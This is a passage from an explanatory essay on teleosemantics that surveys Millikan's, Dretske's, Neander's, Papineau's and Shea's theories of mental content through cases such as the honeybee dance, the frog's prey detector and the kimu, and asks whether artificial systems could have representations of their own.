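# Teleosemantics and whether artificial agents can have their own distinct representations of the world

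## What it is to represent something, and four senses of having one's own representations

Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical theories about what makes one thing stand for another. These theories hold that a state inside an animal, a person or perhaps a machine represents something because of a function, or job, that the state or the systems that produce and use it acquired through natural selection, learning or design. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau published early versions in 1984, and Fred Dretske published another in 1986. Their stock examples come from biology, such as frogs that snap at flies and bacteria that follow a magnetic field.

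Machine-learning researchers also talk about representations, but usually in a weaker sense. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that in machine learning the word covers any way a model encodes data internally so that it can compute with the result. Philosophers require more, because a state can track a feature of the world without standing for it. It is disputed whether trained machines have representations in this stronger sense, and whether a machine could have representations of its own, distinct from those of its makers and everyone else.

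### Vehicle, content and error

Suppose the needle of a car's fuel gauge rests near the letter E. The needle in that position is the vehicle of a representation, the physical item that does the representing. The content is that the tank is almost empty, which is how things must be for the reading to be correct. If the float sticks and the needle points to E when the tank is full, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level, because it still represents the tank as almost empty. A vehicle and its content need not have anything in common, and an orange warning light can have the same content as the needle.

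In a brain, the vehicle may be the firing of a group of neurons, and in an artificial neural network, a pattern of activation across its units. Vehicle and content are easy to confuse. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* identifies this confusion in interpretability research, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers sometimes use "feature" to mean something in the network, such as a direction in its space of activations, and sometimes something in the picture, such as a dog's snout. Finding the units that respond to dogs identifies a vehicle, but doesn't establish whether its content is dogs or only fluffy-looking things.

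Many philosophers treat the possibility of error as essential to representation. Smoke is a sign of fire and the rings in a trunk are a sign of the tree's age, but neither can be mistaken. If there is smoke but no fire, the person who inferred a fire is mistaken. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* distinguishes this "natural meaning" from representation in the robust sense, which allows for misrepresentation. A theory of content therefore has to allow a state to be wrong.

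### Why causes are not enough

The obvious theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. On this theory, a type of state R represents that an F is present if and only if, whenever R occurs, the presence of an F caused it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) uses the example of a woman called Joan to show that a crude causal theory cannot account for error. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat, but one day a small fox causes it. The theory cannot count this as a mistake, though anyone would call it one, because it holds that a state represents whatever causes states of its type. Joan's belief therefore means "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The same reasoning applies to anything else that triggers the state, so the belief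 can never be wrong. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the resulting content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known version to an essay he wrote in 1984, and adds another example: if a blow to the head can cause a "dog" thought, the thought should mean "dog or blow to the head".

*Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, gives two reasons why a causal theory of representation still fails if it counts only reliable causes. First, if a particular cat once triggered somebody's "dog" symbol, it did so in some set of circumstances, and in exactly those circumstances it would do so reliably. Second, some errors are systematic. If a person always takes shrews for mice, shrews reliably cause that person's "mouse" state, so the amended theory implies that the person is never wrong about shrews. It does not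 help much either to say that a state represents what would cause it under ideal conditions. A cat is certain to produce a "cat" state only if the perceiver pays attention and draws the right inferences from the right knowledge, and a theory that mentions knowledge and inference assumes what it is meant to explain.

Fodor's own, cleverer solution relies on a one-way dependence. Shrews cause "mouse" states only because mice do, but mice would still cause them if the person learned to tell the two apart. Fodor proposed that a state represents the cause whose link to it does not depend on the others. *Covariance II* challenges this with the story of Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the tribe trains its children on shrews, and Broomhilda has never seen a mouse. Her inner state would not be linked to shrews if the tribe had no interest in mice, but given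 how she learned, it would not be linked to mice without the shrews. The dependence runs both ways, so Fodor's test gives the content as "shrew or mouse", although she has plainly learned to hunt mice. Fodor could reply that only her present dispositions matter, however she acquired them, a reply the chapter calls ad hoc. The story is contrived, but it does suggest that causal theories leave out the purpose of the training, which was to catch mice.

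Theories based on information instead of causes have the same difficulty. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) imagine a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as those of somebody without the glasses, so the amount of information cannot distinguish her error from accurate perception. Landau and Keren raise a similar objection to correlational studies of neural networks. If dogs normally cause a certain state, and a horse in poor light sometimes does too, the state correlates with both, and the correlation does not determine which of them it represents.

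### What an organ is for

Teleosemantics tries to avoid this difficulty by borrowing biology's distinction between what an item does and what it is for. Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Biologists who call this the function of the stripes usually mean to explain why zebras have them. An effect cannot bring about its own cause, so the explanation refers to the stripes of earlier zebras. Those stripes kept flies off, the zebras that had them left more descendants, and so today's zebras have stripes.

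An item's selected-effects function is the past effect of items of its type that explains why such items still exist. *Functions as Selected Effects* (Neander 1991) gives the standard definition. An organ's proper function is whatever organs of its type did in the organism's ancestors that added to those ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, through relatives as well as offspring) and thereby led natural selection to favour the genes that build such organs.

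Because the definition depends on history, an organ can have a function that it cannot perform. If internal damage stops Joe's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, secreting melatonin is still its function, which is why a doctor would call the gland defective and not merely different. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argues that definitions without history handle such cases badly. The main rival definition identifies a part's function with what it contributes to the working of the larger system. If that contribution has to be something the part can do, a gland that secretes nothing does not have the function of secreting, and so cannot be failing at it. An item can also have a function that it rarely performs. As Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but fertilisation is still their function.

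On this view, Joan's cat state has a function connected with cats because its past usefulness in dealing with cats explains why she still has it. When a fox triggers the state, the state fails to perform that function, much as Joe's gland fails to perform its own, but it keeps the function, and this makes error possible. Teleosemanticists still have to explain which past effects matter and why those effects pick out cats rather than small furry animals in general, and their theories differ on this point. Several of these theories also allow learning or cultural copying to play the role that natural selection plays in Neander's definition. Without some such extension, the approach could hardly apply to a trained machine.

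According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full theory of representation has to answer two questions, though the debate has tended to concentrate on the second. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all, and the content question is what gives it its particular content. Answering one doesn't answer the other. A neuroscientist may be sure that certain cells in the visual cortex represent something and still wonder whether it is an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a patch of texture. A doctor knows what a racing heart indicates, but few philosophers would call a heart rate a representation of excitement. It does count as one on the most permissive usage that Baker and colleagues describe.

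*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) challenges teleosemantics on the status question, arguing that it explains what states mean in systems already organised to use content but cannot explain how such an organisation first appears. Teleosemanticists can fairly reply that having a history of selection does not presuppose that anything has content. The objection seems strongest as a point about origins, but a theory could be right about what makes a state a representation while leaving biologists or engineers to explain how the first representations arose.

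### Four meanings of "its own"

Someone who claims that a machine has its own representation of cats could mean any of four things.

The claim may be only that the machine has a store of information about cats that is numerically distinct from anybody else's, as two copies of a book are two books. Millikan calls such a store in a person a "unicept", and in *Unicepts* (2025) she contrasts it with a concept, which many people can share. Shea, in *Commentary on Ruth Millikan’s ‘Unicepts’*, stresses that two people with very different information can be thinking about exactly the same thing, so separate stores need not differ in subject matter.

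Or the claim may be that the machine has a different way of identifying the same thing. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, wrote about clouds and the sound of a trumpet. She was writing about the same things that her readers saw and heard, but she cannot have identified them by sight or hearing. The classic philosophical example is Venus, which people called Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning without realising that both were the same planet.

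A stronger claim is that the machine's categories pick out different things from ours. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that searches hospital files, weather patterns, traffic records and other data for the reason lifespans in a community are falling. It might find a disease that nobody has named yet, which people could then name. It might also find a factor that cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category in use, so that people would struggle to say what sort of thing it was. The most extreme possibility is content that humans cannot express at all. Cappelen and Dever argue that familiar wording is no evidence against this possibility, because a system could produce English sentences without meaning what an English speaker would mean by them.

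Finally, "its own" can mean that the content does not derive from human interpreters. Philosophers call such content underived. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) sets out, and then disputes, the view that an encyclopedia is about thousands of things only because people made it for their own use.

An agent, or even a gauge, can have its own representations in one of these senses but not the others. Two fuel gauges of the same model have separate needles, but nothing else about their representations is distinct. If someone replaces the float in one with a pressure sensor, that gauge also has its own way of registering the fuel level, but both gauges still represent the same quantity and still get their content from the people who build and read them. If teleosemantics is right, two dogs that know their owner by the same scent don't get the content of their representations from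 anyone else, but their categories and their way of identifying him may be the same. The lifespan system might be the reverse case, with a category that no human has and an output that means something only because epidemiologists treat it as evidence.

Teleosemantics bears more directly on some of the four senses than on others. Most versions are theories of reference, which explain what a state is about and what would make it true, but not how the thinker conceives of the thing. On these versions, Keller's thought that clouds are gathering can have the same content as a sighted person's. Philosophers disagree about how to account for the difference between the two thoughts. Followers of the logician Gottlob Frege add a second layer of meaning, a "mode of presentation". Fodor, in his later work, assigned the difference to the vehicles, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's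 *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. On his view, the morning-star thought and the evening-star thought differ as two words for one planet differ. Having content also does not entail being conscious, since, as Papineau argues, nonconscious states can represent in the fullest sense.

If content depends on function and function depends on history, a complete physical description of a creature at one moment does not settle what its states refer to, which many people find odd. Suppose Joan has a replica, identical to her neuron for neuron, in whom the same brain state survived because it had helped her deal with small foxes. If both women see a fox, the same pattern of firing occurs in both brains, but only Joan is wrong, because the state has a different history in her.

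## How a history of selection fixes content

Joan and her replica have simple, invented histories. For a real creature, a theory has to specify which past successes matter and how they determine one content rather than another. Millikan's theory, which she calls biosemantics, does this in the most detail. It is easiest to follow when applied to signals between animals, because we can observe them directly.

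### Millikan's theory and the honeybee

A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive. According to Millikan, every representation, like the slap, stands between a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped these two systems to work together.

The consumer of a signal has a function, which for the listening beavers is to escape danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan uses this function to determine the signal's content. She considers only the past occasions on which the consumers' response had the benefit that explains why such consumers still exist. The content is what the signals had to correspond to on those occasions for the response to have that benefit. Diving helped beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the slap, and otherwise only wasted energy,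 so a slap represents danger at that place and time.

Millikan calls the conditions under which a representation helped its users in the past "Normal", with a capital N, because they need not be common. Papineau gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose the monkeys give the eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. A needless glance upwards does a monkey little harm, but missing an eagle could kill it, so selection might well favour monkeys that call this readily. Looking up in response to the call benefited monkeys only when there was an eagle, so the call means "eagle" even if it is usually false.

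The honeybee's dance shows what Millikan means by a mapping rule. A forager that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a dance that includes a "waggle run". She is the producer, and the bees that watch her and then fly out are the consumers. The angle of the run varies with the direction of the nectar, and the time she spends waggling varies with its distance. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, suggests as an illustration that two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. If distance is simply proportional to time, the rule is:

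- distance = 200 metres × seconds of waggling
- direction = the sun's direction, turned by the angle between the run and the vertical

A three-second waggle run at 40 degrees to the right of vertical then corresponds to nectar 600 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun. Each extra second of waggling adds 200 metres, and turning the run by ten degrees turns the indicated direction by ten degrees. Millikan stresses this match between changes in the signal and changes in the world, which gives content even to dances that no bee has ever performed. A 3.7-second run at 112 degrees represents nectar 740 metres away, even though no ancestor of the watching bees ever responded to exactly that dance.

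On Millikan's view, this is the right rule because it explains the consumers' past successes. Bees that watched a three-second dance and then flew 600 metres brought back food when there was nectar 600 metres away. The presence of nectar somewhere near the hive would not explain why bees found food by flying 600 metres after one dance and 400 metres after another. A full explanation would also mention gravity and how wings work, but Millikan uses the least detailed explanation that is specific to the behaviour.

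Suppose a forager finds nectar 400 metres away but waggles for three seconds. The watchers fly 200 metres too far. Her dance misrepresents where the nectar is, because the rule that explains past successes pairs three seconds with 600 metres, regardless of what she found. A dance can also be false when the bee makes no mistake. If she waggles for the correct two seconds, but a farmer mowed the clover while she was flying home, the nectar is no longer where her dance indicates.

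The bees that follow the false dance and fly too far might still come across a lime tree in flower and return with plenty of nectar. But they would have succeeded by luck, not in the way that explains why bees follow dances. Papineau makes the same point about a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief about the stream was false.

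### The frog and its food

In a frog, the producer and the consumer are parts of the same animal. The visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving passes by, and the motor system that aims and shoots the tongue consumes that signal. Shea simplifies this by imagining an array of cells in the eye, each of which sends the tongue to a particular location. The thing at that location is usually an insect, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter moves on a fine wire.

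On Millikan's theory, the signal that directs a frog's tongue means that there is frog food at that location. The tongue-snapping system exists today because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them when there was food where the signal sent the tongue. The size, colour and movement of the insects do not explain why eating them helped the frogs. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it as food.

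Critics reply that a frog needed more than food to benefit from a snap. It also needed oxygen and ordinary gravity, yet it would be silly to say that its signal represents the oxygen level. Several of Millikan's interpreters think she can exclude such conditions because they hold equally when the signal is absent, and content should include only what is specific to the signal. A harder objection concerns conditions that vary. An infected fly or a nearby crow may kill the frog, so Neander argued that Millikan's theory implies an absurdly detailed content, something like "uninfected food with no crow about".

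Millikan answers that the light reaching the frog's eye carries no information about infections or crows, so the frog's visual system cannot have the function of producing signals with such a content. It is doubtful whether this is enough, because if most flies around a pond are healthy, a small dark moving dot is nearly as good a sign of healthy food as of food. The answer also relies on what the producer can detect, whereas the original argument for "frog food" relied on what the consumer needs.

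### Bacteria that follow a magnet

Dretske's theory begins with what a state indicates. In his sense, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, given R and suitable background conditions, the probability of C is one. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not hold, just as smoke cannot indicate fire where there is none. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

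He then found a difficulty for this proposal in some bacteria that thrive only where there is no oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, which Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) describes as internal compasses. The lines of the earth's magnetic field slope, so a bacterium that swims along them reaches the mud, where there is little oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet near the water, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. Whether the compass has misled them depends on what it has the function of indicating, which is unclear. It has misled them if its function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but it has been perfectly accurate if its function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

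The distality problem arises because a creature detects a distant condition by detecting something nearer, so if selection favoured indicating one, it also favoured indicating the other. The problem doesn't depend on whether bacteria represent anything, because it also applies to human vision. A person who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object some distance away, not the light coming from it or the pattern of activity in her retinas, although her visual state depends on all three.

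Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, there is no fixed list of nearer signs that its state could have the function of indicating, so its function must be to indicate the distant thing. Adding a second innate detector would not be enough, because the state might then represent "magnetic north or dim light". Philosophers still dispute whether learning solves the problem, and requiring it has the awkward consequence that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything. Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

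Millikan's theory avoids the difficulty because it starts with what benefits the consumer. Light and retinal images did not feed frogs, and magnetic fields kept bacteria alive only by leading them away from oxygen.

Neander wanted to solve the problem without relying on the consumer. Her theory starts with what she calls response functions. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and it has the function of responding in that way if selection favoured it for doing so. Leaving aside a further requirement about similarity, she holds that a sensory state R of a perceptual system has the content "C is present", and not "P is present", where P is some cause nearer to the system, if:

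1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

In the chair example, C is the chair and P is the light it reflects. Selection favoured the eye's response to light because it enabled a response to objects, not the other way round. The second clause therefore picks out the chair.

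Under the first clause, the frog's signal instead represents something small, dark and moving. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some creatures have, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. Past frogs had eyes that reacted to small, dark, moving things, and these eyes spread because such things were often nutritious. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this a producer version of teleosemantics and contrasts it with consumer versions such as Millikan's. On Neander's view, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no perceptual error, even though it gets nothing to eat. Error is still possible, because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

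Neander bases her case for her theory more on science than on intuitions about frogs. According to the review *Karen Neander’s A Mark of the Mental*, she argues that cognitive scientists already describe parts of the brain as having the function of carrying or using information, and that content depends on functions of this kind. She supports the "small, dark and moving" reading with detailed research on how toads catch prey. Standard theories of vision also hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before anything deeper, such as whether it is edible, so it would be odd if a frog's eye skipped the first stage.

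Neander's causal requirement narrows her theory. A thought about tomorrow cannot get its content in this way, because tomorrow does not cause the thought. This is a limitation rather than a counterexample, since she offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual states. Some critics see a problem within perception too, because animals sometimes judge distance from visual cues that correlate with distance but are not effects of it. In those cases, it is hard to see how distance could cause the perceptual state.

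### Papineau on success

Like Millikan, Papineau derives a state's content from the behaviour it leads to, but he states the idea as a general formula. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve some end E. Then R represents the condition C that would ensure that B brings about E.

The content of a signal now depends on E, but selection never favours an organ for one effect alone. In Neander's example, a new form of haemoglobin increased antelopes' oxygen uptake, which let them climb higher to better pasture, which made them healthier and more fertile. All of these effects helped the new form to spread. Similarly, a frog's snap catches an insect, which fills the frog's stomach, which puts nutrients into its blood, which helps it reproduce. If E is reproduction, the frog's signal might represent a "reproduction enhancer".

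For this reason, Papineau concluded in 2003 that the frog's signal has no determinate content. He has since changed his mind because of an idea from Neander. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is there to produce, at the level of analysis where it appears as a single unanalysed part. The heart helps to supply the body with oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood. If the lungs fail, the body gets no oxygen even though nothing is wrong with the heart. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but cannot swallow it, the prey-catching system is not at fault. That system's specific function is to catch insects, so the signal that guides it represents a flying insect in a certain direction.

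Although this idea is Neander's, she concluded that the frog represents a "small, dark thing". Papineau attributes this to a further assumption in her 1995 paper, that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. If that were so, a healthy frog could not be wrong just because a speck of mud flew past.

Papineau's formula leads to a richer theory for creatures that have beliefs and desires. Physiological research suggests that a frog has separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping from looming objects, and that no channel can use another's information. A person, by contrast, can use one belief in pursuing many different desires. Papineau treats a desire as a consumer whose specific function is to produce a certain result, which is the desire's content. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition under which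 actions based on it would satisfy the desires it is combined with. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the content of that belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which going there would get her food.

The account of desire has obvious exceptions. John may want to bury his broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, though no such desire has ever had an effect that selection could favour. A desire for sunny weather cannot make the weather sunny. Papineau could reply that basic desires and beliefs give content to their component concepts, which people can then combine into desires with no selection history of their own. That seems the right kind of reply, but nobody has yet worked it out in enough detail to show that it succeeds.

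The account of belief has a similar gap. Nobody acts on a single belief. The person who goes to the fridge also has beliefs about where it is and whether she can walk there. Papineau proposes to find the conditions under which whole sets of beliefs lead to success, and then to work out the content of each belief by comparing the sets that contain it. But even if every belief in a set is true, the action may fail because of something she has no beliefs about.

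Some false beliefs may also be useful because they are false. Papineau considers the finding that most healthy people overrate their social standing, and supposes for the sake of argument that this error evolved to keep people enterprising. The belief then seems to perform its function only when it is false. He replies that it has two functions, just as an animal's large earlobes might help it both to hear and to keep cool. One function is to boost confidence. The other, which determines the belief's content, is to guide action towards whatever the person wants. For example, if someone enters a popularity contest for the $100 prize because she believes that people admire her, she needs that belief to be true in order to win.

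### Shea's theory, which has no consumer

Millikan's and Papineau's theories both require a consumer that is separate from the representation. A beehive and a simplified frog each have one, but in brains, signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between regions, and it is often impossible to say in a principled way which region consumes which signal. Shea therefore looks at what the whole system achieves. He calls his theory varitel semantics because both the functions and the relations that determine content can vary from case to case.

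On this theory, representations occur where three conditions hold. The first is that the system produces some outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and relevant circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not meet this standard, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does.

Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, so that the system produces it now partly because of what the same outcome led to in the past. For Shea, this process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or contribution to the survival of the individual organism. All three apply to the mountain chickadee, a small bird that hides food and finds it again. Selection favoured ancestors that recovered their food, each bird learns from its own successes, and eating the food it recovers keeps the bird alive to search again. Deliberate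 design can take the place of these processes. Shea calls an outcome a task function if it is robust and was either stabilised by one of these processes or intended by a designer.

Finally, the system must achieve the outcome through internal components that stand in exploitable relations to the world. The simplest such relation is correlation. The firing of a cell in the frog's eye raises the probability that there is a fly at a certain place. It also correlates, probably more closely, with a pattern of light on the retina. But the correlation with flies directly explains how the frog catches them, while the correlation with the light pattern helps explain this only because the pattern itself correlates with flies. Shea's answer to the distality problem is that content comes from the correlations that explain success without such an intermediate step.

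The other relation is structural correspondence, in which relations among a set of internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Rats have "place cells", each of which is active when the rat is in a particular location. The pattern of which cells tend to activate one another corresponds to the distances between the locations, and a rat can use this pattern to plan a short route before it moves.

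Such correspondences are easy to find, so Shea needs a way to tell which ones fix content. He suggests asking how much the system's chance of success would change if a correspondence became more or less accurate. In an experiment by Constantinescu and colleagues (2016), people learned about cartoon birds whose legs and necks varied in length. Distances between patterns of brain activity matched how much the birds differed in the two lengths combined. A good match with leg length alone would have helped people somewhat in changing one bird into another with the least adjustment, but a good match with both lengths would have helped more. The brain states therefore represent positions in the two-dimensional space of leg and neck lengths.

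Combining history with present-day structure in this way has drawn criticism. Sánchez, in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, questions whether the parts of the theory fit together. Shea, in answering his reviewers, reports Egan's objection that the combination makes content redundant in explaining behaviour and relies on a pragmatic element he has not acknowledged. Shea replies that the three features tend to occur together because learning and selection both make useful outcomes more robust. Knowing that a system has all three therefore lets us predict much more about it than knowing its wiring alone. This is a reasonable defence of talking about representations, but it does not alone show that each of them has one exact content.

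### Properties that always occur together

Fodor thought that selection could not fix exact contents. Suppose the small, dark, moving things in a frog's pond are exactly the flies. Then a frog that snaps at flies always snaps at small, dark, moving things, and vice versa, so both habits are equally useful. Biologists could say that the frog detects flies or that it detects small, dark, moving things, and Fodor argued that nothing in the history of its detector would make one description better. If content depends on which description somebody prefers, the theory has not explained content in terms of natural facts.

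The usual reply to Fodor's argument is that selection is a causal process, and properties that always occur together can have different effects. If all the red pills in a cabinet are aspirin and all the aspirin pills are red, only the aspirin cures a headache. Shea argues that being small and black never helped a frog to survive, so the signal does not represent small black things. Neander's theory also relies on causal facts, but they concern what triggers the signal, and a fly triggers it by being small, dark and moving. Fodor's argument therefore fails against both theories, but the reply cannot show which is right.

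Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving food, which includes every property that played a part in selection. Manolo Martínez argues that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, here flies. Shea does not think the frog settles the matter. On his theory, the signal is indeterminate between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he coins the word "flyish" for its content. He does not regard this as a defect, because the distinction would explain nothing in such a simple system.

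Dennett also accepts some indeterminacy. Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and says it would explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog. This position is sensible as long as the indeterminacy does not spread to human thought, and there is some reason to think it doesn't. The more parts a system has, the more their contents have to fit together for the system to work. Shea discusses a brain circuit that judges either the colour or the motion of a display of dots. Two of its states each have two possible contents. One might represent that most of the dots are red or that the overall colour is mostly red. The other might represent that the reward depends on the colour of most of the dots or on the overall colour. Only two of the four combinations explain the animal's choices.

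### The kimu

In 1992, Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to show that Millikan's theory can give a state the wrong content altogether. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that puts their brains into a state, B, whenever they see something red. These kimu enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun. The snorf, which prey on the kimu, hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads.

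Millikan's theory implies that B represents a place free of snorf, though it seems natural to say that B represents red and that the kimu climb because they want to see it. Seeing red never in itself benefited any kimu, and the mechanism spread because B led them to where there were no snorf. Pietroski finds this implication incredible. Kimu alive today may never have met a snorf and might not recognise one in front of them. They would also run eagerly towards a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf.

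Millikan accepts the implication. In her view, the objection rests on confusing what a state represents with what causes it, and the two often differ. Nutritiousness is invisible, so it cannot cause a perceptual state, yet it would be strange to deny that a tortoise can recognise its food. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than wanting to see red. This is less persuasive, since people often climb hills to look at sunrises.

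Papineau's reply is stronger. He points out that Pietroski's original story includes only a simple mechanism that reacts to red and keeps the kimu away from snorf. Readers tend to imagine a general-purpose visual system that could also help a kimu find apples or avoid blood. If the kimu had such a system, its states would have to serve all these purposes, and B might well represent red. If B only gets the kimu out of danger, "snorf-free" is a much less strange reading. Shea adds that people probably imagine the kimu having conscious experiences of red, and he sees little reason to trust intuitions about such a simple creature. His own theory gives the content as "the snorf-free direction", whereas Neander's gives it as "red".

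The red flag case does not decide between Neander's theory and Millikan's, because it shows only that red things trigger B, which everyone agrees on. On Neander's theory, the kimu that runs to the flag is right about the colour and unlucky that snorf are nearby, while on Millikan's it has made a fatal mistake about where the snorf are. Pietroski is right that an observer needs to know about red to predict where a kimu will go next, but an observer who knew only about red could not explain why there are creatures that climb hills at dawn.

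### The same detector with different contents

If Millikan is right, two creatures can have identical detectors and represent different things with them. A second species of frog might have the same cells in its eyes, responding to the same small, dark, moving things, but with the cells driving its legs instead of its tongue. Suppose these cells evolved because they helped the frogs jump away from biting flies. The signal that represents food in the first species would then represent a biting fly in the second, even though recordings from the eyes alone would show no difference.

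Papineau reaches a similar result about the kimu. Connecting the same red detector to more kinds of behaviour, each with its own end, can change its content from "snorf-free" to "red". Shea describes a more realistic case. Humans and many other animals have a system that roughly counts the things they perceive. They use it to choose the larger of many kinds of collection, and they learn from the rewards, so it represents number in general. A simpler animal might have a mechanism that works the same way from moment to moment but evolved only to help it follow the larger of two shoals of fish. In that animal, the same internal state would represent only the number of fish of its own kind.

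Neander's theory allows less variation, since both species of frog would represent something small, dark and moving. It still allows some, because a detector can be selected for responding to only some of the things that trigger it. If two species had identical detectors that fired at both red and orange, but one species' detector had evolved to respond to red berries and the other's to orange ones, the states would differ in content on her theory too.

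These are differences between species. All kimu inherit state B from the same successful ancestors, so they all share whatever content selection gives it. To represent something that no other kimu does, a kimu would need a state whose function came from its own life.

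## How one individual comes to have representations that nobody else has

Every kimu inherits state B with the rest of its brain, but much of what a person thinks about is too recent or too local for her ancestors to have encountered. Her ancestors never benefited from responding correctly to microwave ovens or celebrities (Garson's examples), or to the dentist she saw last week. For decades, critics have suspected that teleosemantics works for frogs but not for most human thought.

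Teleosemanticists have two main replies. Millikan holds that an evolved mechanism can pass functions on to the things it makes, even when nothing like them has existed before. Dretske holds that a state can acquire a function through what its owner learns.

### New functions from old mechanisms

Identical twins can have body parts with different functions, as Millikan shows in *A Bet With Peacocke* (2021). One twin plays the violin and has calluses on the left fingertips, while the other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the side of the right thumb. The same genes produced all of these calluses, yet some are there to protect fingertips and one is there to protect a thumb. The general description that a callus protects the skin beneath it from whatever keeps rubbing there fits all of them, as well as their ancestors' calluses. Selection favoured the ability to grow calluses because they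 had this protective effect.

Millikan calls a function of this kind relational because it consists in producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. Her best-known example is a chameleon whose skin changes to match what it is sitting on. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, breaks the example into steps. Through selection, the mechanism that rearranges the skin's pigments acquired the relational function of matching the skin to the surface below. When a chameleon climbs on to a mottled branch, the mechanism has, for the moment, the function of producing exactly that mottled pattern, which perhaps no chameleon has had before. The pattern in turn has the function of hiding the animal from predators, because the mechanism matches colours in order to hide it.

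The pattern's function is a derived function. In general, a new item has F2 as a derived function if:

1. the mechanism that made the item has both F1 and F2 among its functions;
2. the mechanism performs F2 by first performing F1; and
3. the mechanism made the item in roughly the way in which such mechanisms successfully performed F1 in the past.

For the chameleon, F1 is matching the surface and F2 is hiding the animal. The second condition prevents a new item from inheriting unrelated functions. If the pigment mechanism also helped keep the chameleon warm in some independent way, the mottled pattern would not have the function of keeping it warm. The third condition requires only a rough resemblance because mechanisms sometimes produce the wrong result. A pattern that comes out too dark still has the function of hiding the chameleon, and a slip in reasoning can still produce a belief.

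Roloff notes that chameleons may change colour partly or wholly to signal to one another, but bees are just as good an example. Even a completely new dance has the derived function of sending other bees to one particular place, because the mechanism that produces dances has the function of sending them wherever the forager found nectar.

Roloff applies the same reasoning to a person who hears about democracy for the first time. Suppose humans have an evolved mechanism whose relational function is to set up a place in memory for collecting information about whatever the person has just encountered. When the person hears about democracy, the mechanism has the function of setting up a place for democracy. That place then has the derived function of collecting information about democracy, although democracy played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

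Garson doubts that derived functions can explain so much. A bee can produce new dances only because parts of the dance vary, such as its angle and duration, and changing these can't make the dance about communism. Roloff answers that this limit applies only to bees. Their dances always concern nectar and only the location changes, but a mechanism for forming concepts could let the subject vary too. This answers the objection in principle, but psychologists would have to find out whether human brains contain such a mechanism, and Millikan concedes that nobody yet knows much about the general principles of conceptual development.

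Garson also finds it inelegant to deny new items a function of the ordinary kind and then give them one of a lesser kind. This complaint is weaker, because the lesser kind doesn't require a second theory. If the function of the chameleon's mechanism is to hide the animal by matching whatever is underneath, then saying that a particular pattern is there to hide it on a particular branch describes the same function in a specific case.

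A new belief can also concern things that will never affect the person who has it. A belief about all stars, for example, covers stars so distant that nothing from them could ever reach the believer. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke asked why, on Millikan's theory, such a belief is not merely about the stars that can affect the believer, since only those could make it useful or useless. Millikan replies that the content comes from a general rule, and that ordinary cases in the past established the rule. People mostly form beliefs about small groups in which every member matters, such as the belief that all the cookies are gone. She adds that no mechanism could adjust a person's beliefs according to which of their consequences would one day affect that person. Her reply assumes, as she says, that humans have a specialised mechanism for general beliefs, but it explains how a belief's content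 can go beyond its usefulness.

### Functions from an individual's own learning

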